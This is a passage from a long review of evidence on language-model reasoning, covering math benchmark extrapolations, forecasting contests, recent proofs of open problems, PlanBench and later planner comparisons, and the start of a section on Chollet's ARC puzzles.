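People usually do better when they slow down, but it is less clear that models do. Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt greatly reduced the errors, but their benchmark contains only traps, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a possible trap could also raise its score. Li and colleagues scored both halves of each pair and found a clear improvement in only one of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and that improvement was small.

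SimpleBench compares models and people on a fixed set of questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes 213 questions with six options each, and five runs per model. Random guessing would score 16.7%. A table from November 2025 lists an August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 17.8%, o1-preview at 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, worse than guessing, which suggests that the questions steered it toward wrong options. By September 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, compared with 83.7% for people.

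The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, its margin of error is at least five percentage points either way, so the best models are about level with these people rather than clearly ahead. The standard prompt also describes the model as always picking "the most realistic answer". This is a milder version of the hint that helped GPT-3 with Hofstadter's questions, and people who ask a chatbot about a car wash don't include it.

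## Extrapolated test scores in school and competition mathematics

In 2021, two groups forecast how large a language model would have to be to reach a given score in mathematics. Each tested several sizes of a model on thousands of problems, plotted score against size and extended the curve. Both arrived at models far too large for anyone to build. A handful of trick questions can show only that a particular model fails, but this method produces a numerical forecast, which is easier to check than most sceptical claims.

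Both groups assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points to the score. If a model with one billion parameters scores 10% and one with ten billion scores 15%, the trend gives 20% for a hundred billion. Such a forecast holds only if everything else stays the same, including the training text, the prompt and the method for choosing an answer.

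### Competition problems

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing. In one problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven: two yellows, or any of six pairs of different colours. A program marks only the final answer. To gauge difficulty, the researchers gave 20 problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

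The language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The largest GPT-2 scored highest, after the researchers trained it on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then on the benchmark's own training problems. GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large, had none of this training and scored 5.2% after seeing eight problems with their answers. GPT-2's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake caused errors in the rest of the solution, and added that written solutions might help once models wrote more reliably.

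"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that, on a log-linear trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3. The paper concluded that larger models and budgets would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue", and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

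### Twenty-six tenfold steps

The published scores are enough to reproduce the estimate:

1. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%. The largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%, a gain of 1.5 points.
2. A 15-fold increase is log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18 tenfold steps, so each tenfold step adds about 1.3 points.
3. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 tenfold steps.
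4. Multiplying 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters by 10²⁶ gives about 10³⁵.

The measurements span little more than one order of magnitude, and the forecast extends them by another 26, so tiny changes in the scores would change the forecast enormously.

| Change to the calculation | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|
| None | 10³⁵ |
| Smallest model scores 4.9% instead of 5.4% | 10²⁹ |
| Smallest model scores 5.9% instead of 5.4% | 10⁴⁸ |
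| S-shaped curve through the original two scores | 10¹⁹ |

Half a percentage point is 25 of the 5,000 test problems, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if the scores had no error, the result would depend on the choice of curve. Scores must lie between 0% and 100%, so an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first and steepens towards the middle, is at least as reasonable as a straight line. The figure of 10³⁵ was therefore a very unreliable estimate. But even 10¹⁹ parameters is about 57 million times the size of GPT-3, so every version of the calculation supports the advice not to wait for larger models.

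### Word problems for schoolchildren

GSM8K, the benchmark that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is much easier. Its 8,500 word problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one of the paper's sample problems, six people at a party have three 12-packs of soda. Three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. That leaves 36 − 22 = 14 cans, but the paper's solution adds a stray 3 to the number of cans drunk and gives 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so a model that made no mistakes could still score slightly below 100%.

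"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" reported results for versions of GPT-3 that were trained on grade-school math problems and could use a calculator. In what it called a naive extrapolation, the paper estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. It also gave a reason for the difficulty: a model writing one word after another has no way to correct itself. This resembles LeCun's argument about accumulating errors.

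Their remedy was to train a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution is right. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the program kept the one that the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Writing out the working also helped. A six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% of the problems when it did so, but only 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give the answer straight away. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite, but with a smaller model and harder problems, so their result did not show that written working was useless in general.

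### From 7% to 50%

The next advance came in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with worked solutions in the prompt of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters. Without a verifier, PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, beating the specially trained version of GPT-3 that used one.

In June 2022 another Google team announced Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The team continued PaLM's next-word training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas intact. They gave it four worked examples and no calculator. On MATH, the largest Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem and 50.3% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers.

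Voting works here because a model's wrong answers are usually scattered over many values, so the right answer can be the most common one even if it appears in only a third of the attempts. A smaller Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with voting, passing the 40% mark with about 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the 2021 trend required.

### Forecasters with money at stake

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped build MATH, and his research group set up a contest to predict scores on the benchmark. It ran on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2022 would be 12.7%. The actual figure was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their probability distribution (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

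The miss was that large partly because of timing. Google released Minerva's result on the day the question closed. If the release had come a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their prediction for 2025 is a better measure of their error. They expected a score just over 50% by then, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high at the time, and Minerva reached it three years early. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a prediction about 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

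Steinhardt thinks that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence is anecdotal. One person, for example, told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters were too optimistic, however, about progress on a test that uses images altered to fool the model.

Steinhardt adjusted his expectations quickly after Minerva. In July 2022 he published a forecast for June 2023, and the result fell at its 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Other forecasters were slower to adjust. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in a tournament that summer, a group of generalists with strong records at first gave only about a 5% chance that scores on MATH would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva.

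The best score had passed 55% by June 2023, when a version of GPT-4 with further training reached 69.6%. Steinhardt estimated that a larger and better-trained model would account for about six points of the rise since Minerva. His main explanation for the rest was that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the model's own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code, but the contest's rules excluded that result. A program can try a thousand possible answers to a problem, so allowing code tests the ability to write a short script more than the ability to find a solution.

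OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and reported that it scored 74% on the AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which lacked o1's new reinforcement learning. Hendrycks and colleagues had put AIME problems in the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, where GPT-2 scored about 4%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. That score is weaker evidence because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

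### What broke each curve

These results came from several changes at once, but some comparisons isolate one change reasonably well.

| Change | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger base model | PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters, GSM8K | 4.1% | 56.5% |
| Larger base model | PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters, MATH | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Written steps | GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, GSM8K | 5.2% | 20.6% |
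| Mathematical text | PaLM to Minerva, 540 billion parameters, GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Mathematical text | PaLM to Minerva, 540 billion parameters, MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| Voting | PaLM, 540 billion parameters, GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Voting | Minerva, 540 billion parameters, MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-4o to o1, AIME 2024 | 12% | 74% |

The last comparison is the least clean, because OpenAI has not said exactly how the two models differ.

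On GSM8K, most of the improvement came from model size. Cobbe's models already wrote out their steps, so chain of thought alone can't explain why PaLM did so much better than the old trend implied. A straight line through the scores of PaLM's smallest and largest versions reaches 80% at about 3.6 trillion parameters, roughly 2,800 times fewer than the 10¹⁶ that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated. Minerva reached 78.5% with 540 billion parameters and voting, and Steinhardt cites a result of 82% from later in 2022, which another team achieved by training a model on written-out reasoning. The estimate was therefore badly wrong, and most of the evidence against it came from ordinary base models.

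On MATH, by contrast, making PaLM 67 times larger added only 7.3 points. A straight line through those scores reaches 40% at about 4 × 10¹⁹ parameters, and an S-shaped curve reaches it at about 4 × 10¹³, still some 80 times the size of the largest PaLM. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that adding parameters alone would have been a very expensive way to reach 40%. Training a small GPT-2 on their exercises had helped it about as much as a 130-fold increase in size, which hinted at what would work better.

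Whether Minerva refutes the claim about scaling depends on whether training on specialised text counts as scaling. The training method was still next-word prediction, so anyone who counts more data as scaling can count this too. On that view, scaling took a language model to 33.6%, and voting accounted for the rest of its score. A defender of the 2021 paper could fairly count reinforcement learning among the new algorithms it called for, but taking the most common of 64 answers is hardly a "conceptual and algorithmic" breakthrough. GPT-4's score doesn't resolve the question, because outsiders don't know the model's size and so can't place the score on the curve.

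### The olympiad

The answer to a MATH or AIME problem is a number or a short expression, and a model may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write full proofs for six new problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

The organisers write new problems every year, so a model can't have seen the solutions during training, but it may have seen similar problems. A committee also chose each competition problem knowing that a talented teenager could solve it in a few hours, whereas nobody has that assurance about an open research problem.

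### Problems that nobody had solved

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 major open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The company presented 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. On average, each result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems, but even one success would have been remarkable a few years earlier.

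For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. OpenAI's later announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), included two more results with Lean proofs. In one, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how sharply waves can stay focused over time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese site DoNews, says the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation.

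The other result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns lists of conditions on true-or-false variables, with at most three variables in each condition. The hypothesis was that any method of finding out whether all the conditions can hold together takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can check every step of such a proof, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the right statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann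 Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities did this. They took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already examined it, and confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the October results may be better evidence of what a model can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's results in early October came from a single prompt. Torres also lists Aaronson's post on the news, titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The joke shows how far these systems' behaviour has moved from what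 many people took Bender's phrase to imply.

### Why recall cannot explain a new proof

A model that answers a question from MATH may have read the solution on a website. Claude could not have read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one down. Somebody may have published a solution to an obscure problem in a forgotten journal, and a model that finds it has done a useful literature search but no new mathematics. Such an overlooked solution is very unlikely for a problem that specialists have followed closely for decades.

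Guessing is no better an explanation, because a random string of Lean code has practically no chance of passing a proof checker. If a model only had to answer whether a conjecture is true, guessing would be right half the time.

The models did rely on things they had memorised. Torres cites a number theorist who said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on theorems they have learned, and their new contribution is choosing and combining them. When people said that models could only repeat their training text, they did not have in mind settling century-old problems this way, though a sceptic can still call it recombination.

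The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even clearer case. Most experts believed it, and hundreds of papers had used it as an assumption. If a model had repeated the prevailing view in its training text, its answer would have been that the hypothesis was true.

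## Generated planning problems

People write competition problems and trick questions by hand, so there are few of them, and old ones leak into training data. A program can generate planning problems in any number and at any size, and another program can check the answers. From 2022 on, Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used such problems to argue that language models retrieve plans they have read and can't work out new ones.

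### Stacking three blocks

A planning problem describes the world as a set of facts, such as "block A is on the table". The facts true at a given moment make up the state. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (its add list) and the facts it makes false (its delete list). Performing action a in state s produces the state (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a). The problem also includes an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions are true when the action happens and the final state contains the goal. A program called a validator checks this step by step and accepts any valid plan, so testers don't need an answer key.

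In Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in planning research, a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table or stack it on another block. It can take only a block with nothing on top. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps.

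| Step | Plain words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast c from a |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb c |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack b |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome b from c |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack a |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome a from b |

Even this small problem takes some foresight. Someone who took the two goals in the order given would put A on B first, then have to take A off again to put B on C.

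The last column gives the same plan for an obfuscated problem, which keeps the logical structure but replaces the meaningful names. The words come from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built for language models. "C is on A" becomes "object c craves object a". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony" and a held block is "pain". The prompt explains every action in these terms. For example, the action "attack b" requires province b, planet b and harmony to be true, then makes all three false and pain b true. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits.

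Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that solves such problems by search. Starting from the initial state, it finds the actions whose preconditions hold, works out the states they lead to and repeats this until it reaches the goal, usually guided by an estimate of the remaining distance. It ignores what names mean and checks only whether they match. If each name has its own replacement, every state and action has one counterpart in the obfuscated problem, and translating a valid plan word for word gives another valid plan. Small problems are also easy to search completely. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements on the table and five have 501, but ten have about 59 million.

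### GPT-4 and the renamed blocks

PlanBench contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 206 of them (34.3%) after seeing one solved example. It solved 26 when the problems used misleading words and 12 when they used random names.

An easier test in the same benchmark suggests why. The prompt gave a problem and its solution, then the same problem with its goals reordered, so the model could copy the solution. InstructGPT, the newer version of GPT-3, solved 77.8% of these problems but only 6.8% of those it had to plan for itself.

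In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that such models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They supported this in-principle claim with the constant-time argument as well as test scores. They attributed the models' failures to approximate retrieval, meaning that a model produces something similar to the plans in its training text without making sure that the steps fit together. They thought this also explained why other researchers had credited the models with planning. A model can list sensible steps for a wedding, and the list looks like a plan until somebody tries to carry it out and finds that one step interferes with another.

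The misleading words might have lowered the scores for reasons mostly unrelated to planning. A model must ignore the associations of a word like "attack", and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers because its safety filter blocked them. But GPT-4 did even worse with random names, which have no such associations. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) also described giving GPT-4 a key that translated each misleading term back into blocks and hands. Its score reached only 10%, but should have risen to about 34% if vocabulary had been the only obstacle.

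The diagnosis looks right for GPT-4, and it also fits the other models of the time without reasoning training. The best of them on the plain problems, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and none solved even 5% of the problems with misleading words. But "cannot" implies that no later model would do better, which these results can't establish.

### Letting a program check the guesses

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a role for language models in planning. In their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, the model suggests a plan, an external validator checks it and reports any errors, and the model tries again. Within 15 rounds, this raised accuracy to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Accuracy reached only about 10% when Blocksworld was described in misleading words.

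Every plan this loop outputs has passed the check, so it is correct if the description of the actions is correct. But the loop may never output a plan. If GPT-4 had a 34% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 15 independent attempts without feedback would produce a valid plan about 99.8% of the time. The loop did worse than that even with feedback, which suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems. The gap is larger for the problems with misleading words, where 15 independent attempts with a 4.3% chance each would succeed about 48% of the time.

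They argue that the checker has to be external because language models are poor at checking their own work. They had tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, which requires different colours for any two connected points. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, it did worse than when it gave only its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

### o1 on the same 600 problems

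Within about a week of o1-preview's release in September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on PlanBench. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random names, where the earlier models had scored at or close to zero. Retrieval of familiar wording can't easily explain the 37.3%, because nobody had published plans using those random names. But the three sets of problems are logically the same, so the large drop also means that o1-preview still depended heavily on familiar words.

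o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 plain problems that had six to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. A constant error rate per step, as in LeCun's formula, can't account for this. The model had solved 97.8% of the original problems, which needed between two and 16 steps. Even if all of them had needed only two, that score would imply an error rate of about 1.1% per step, and a model with that rate would still solve about 64% of 40-step problems. Larger problems also have more blocks to keep track of, and o1-preview may not have been able to reason for long enough. The amount of text it wrote before answering levelled off as the problems got harder, which Valmeekam and colleagues took as a sign that OpenAI had capped the amount.

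### Apple's adjustable puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models, too, fail beyond a certain level of difficulty. The team tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Two were Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the third, red and blue checkers swap places along a line. In the fourth, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

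Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and a simulator checking every move. For R1 and Claude, they also tested matching models that didn't write a long chain of thought. On small puzzles, these did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models' scores collapsed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

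The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. The Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and each move uses about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for 13 disks. But most of the models collapsed at about eight disks, where the whole solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen answers that models may stop before they reach the limit, and one had written that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks but pointed out that, with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255, which is too early for a lack of space to have caused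 the failure.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were right. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues said. However, one of Apple's own experiments supports Lawsen's view that the models knew the method. When the prompt contained the complete algorithm, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models therefore probably had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, as in Sinha's adding experiments, rather than finding a plan.

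His other main objection was correct. The boat in River Crossing held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, but the Apple team had scored the models as failing on those puzzles. The team left them out of the revised paper and wrote that its main finding stands, since the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and three pairs take only 11 crossings.

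In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four disks onward and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

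On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this 98 times and then crossing once more solves the puzzle in 197 crossings, with hardly any decisions. A boat for three allows far fewer safe moves, and most of the obvious ones don't lead to a solution. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find, which weakens any conclusion drawn from a graph of accuracy against puzzle size.

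### 360 new problems against the best planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made a broader comparison, testing language models against the programs that win planning competitions. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which also covers models from 2026, they generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

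Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the formal description of the problem, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues counted only plans that passed a validator. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each problem. The obfuscated version replaced every name with a random string.

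| System | Solved, of 360 | Solved when obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The 2024 claim still describes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, the two models without reasoning training, fairly well, but on the wide reading it is wrong. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, many times the length at which the models Apple tested had collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi. Obfuscation also reduces newer models' performance less. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when they were obfuscated, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

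A model might get around the obfuscation by recognising the familiar domain behind it. In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, and never recognised the other four.

| Domain and task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
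| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack: serve children sandwiches that suit their allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic: take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
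| Spanner: gather spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven problems out of 104 in the domains it recognised and seven out of 141 in the domains it didn't. If its success had depended mainly on recognising the domain, it should have lost far more in the second group. Approximate retrieval is therefore a poor explanation of these results, at least if it means finding a known plan for a known kind of problem. The model wrote more before answering the obfuscated problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the unfamiliar names still made the problems harder.

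Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is less certain, because it is only 11 problems and single attempts are noisy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, solved 31 of the Spanner problems with ordinary names and 41 with random ones, although random names are very unlikely to have helped. The lead also depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where the plans repeat the same few actions many times. On the other six domains together, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156 problems, compared with 158 for DecStar, 171 for LAMA and 181 for Scorpion Maidu. Frontier models are now roughly as good as competition planners at finding some valid plan, but they do well in different domains.

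### The shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest one, called optimal planning, is usually much harder, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, published in April 2026 by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports results that seem to contradict this. The team gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems for which the length of the shortest plan can be calculated with a formula.

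In most of their problems, each existing tower contains at most one goal block (a block that belongs in the new tower). Each block on top of a goal block must be moved to the table, which takes two actions. Putting each goal block except the lowest in place then takes two more. For a set T of goal blocks, the shortest plan therefore has Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1) actions, where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks on top of it, and block 16 has three. Gemini found the shortest plan, which has 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

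It also found a shortest plan of 766 steps for a problem with 104 towers. In one set of 43 problems, where every tower had one goal block, it produced 14 valid plans, nine of them as short as possible. It produced 13 valid plans when the researchers rewrote the same problems as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks.

These problems are unusually kind to a simple strategy, though. A solver that clears every goal block and then builds the new tower from the bottom up gets the shortest plan automatically, without comparing it with any other. Bohnet and colleagues tested this with 50 problems in which each tower held two goal blocks and the new tower drew on the old ones in turn. The best move for one block now depended on another. Gemini produced 18 valid plans, and only five were as short as possible. Most of the others were about 25% to 35% too long. The share of all problems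 with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (The main text puts the rate of valid plans at about 58% for both sets, but the tables in the appendix give 33% and 36%.)

This fits the other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the planning problems about sandwiches and spanners, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs when one simple pattern was enough. Kambhampati and colleagues said in 2024 that the real difficulty in planning lies in steps that interfere with one another. They were too pessimistic about whether language models could handle such steps at all, but the models still have the most trouble with them.

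Bohnet and colleagues also report that Gemini did much better than classical planners, including one that guarantees the shortest plan, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem. Under that limit, LAMA failed on every problem with more than 24 towers. With 30 minutes per problem, it solved 28 of Corrêa's 45 Blocksworld problems. The comparison shows that Gemini can find short plans where a quick search fails, but a longer search might have found them too.

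### Guarantees and cost

A language model that fails may return a wrong plan that looks just like a right one, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of Corrêa's 360 problems unsolved, and a user without a validator could not easily have told which ones. Adding a validator, much as Kambhampati's group proposed, fixes this with little computation, but it can't supply a plan that the model never finds.

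o1-preview also often failed to recognize that a problem had no solution. A planner can prove this by searching every reachable state without finding the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems. It correctly called 27 of them unsolvable but wrote full plans for 54. In one answer, it counted block a as "on" c because a was on b and b was on c, which the rules don't allow. With random names, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. These figures are from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but neither of the later comparisons with planners included impossible problems.

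Language models also use far more computing power. In 2024, o1-preview took about 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents for each plain PlanBench problem. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. In the later comparison, the planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needed more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy use at several orders of magnitude.

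There is therefore little practical reason to use a language model for problems already written in a planner's formal language. But most people who need a plan don't have such a description, and a classical planner can't start without one. A language model can work from an ordinary request with details missing. Corrêa's experiment didn't test this, because every system received the formal version.

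## Abstraction puzzles designed to defeat memorisation

Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognised half of the planning domains after every name in them was replaced with a random string, so renaming doesn't always make a problem new. François Chollet had taken a more thorough approach in 2019, designing a test in which every problem has its own rule, so that recognising the kind of problem doesn't help much.

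### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a high score on a particular task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its builders can achieve that score by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using a general ability that also applies to other tasks. A chess program may have no such ability, in which case its skill reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

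He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". The definition, as quoted in Turing Post's *FOD#57*, takes account of what is built into a system, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

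Chollet's definition is also his reply to a common complaint. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a program learned to do something clever, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet largely sides with the critics. He holds that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, as an attempt at such a task.

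### A few examples and a hidden rule

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, usually three, with cells in up to ten colours. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. This takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which he says any four- or five-year-old has. It includes counting, symmetry and what makes something an object.

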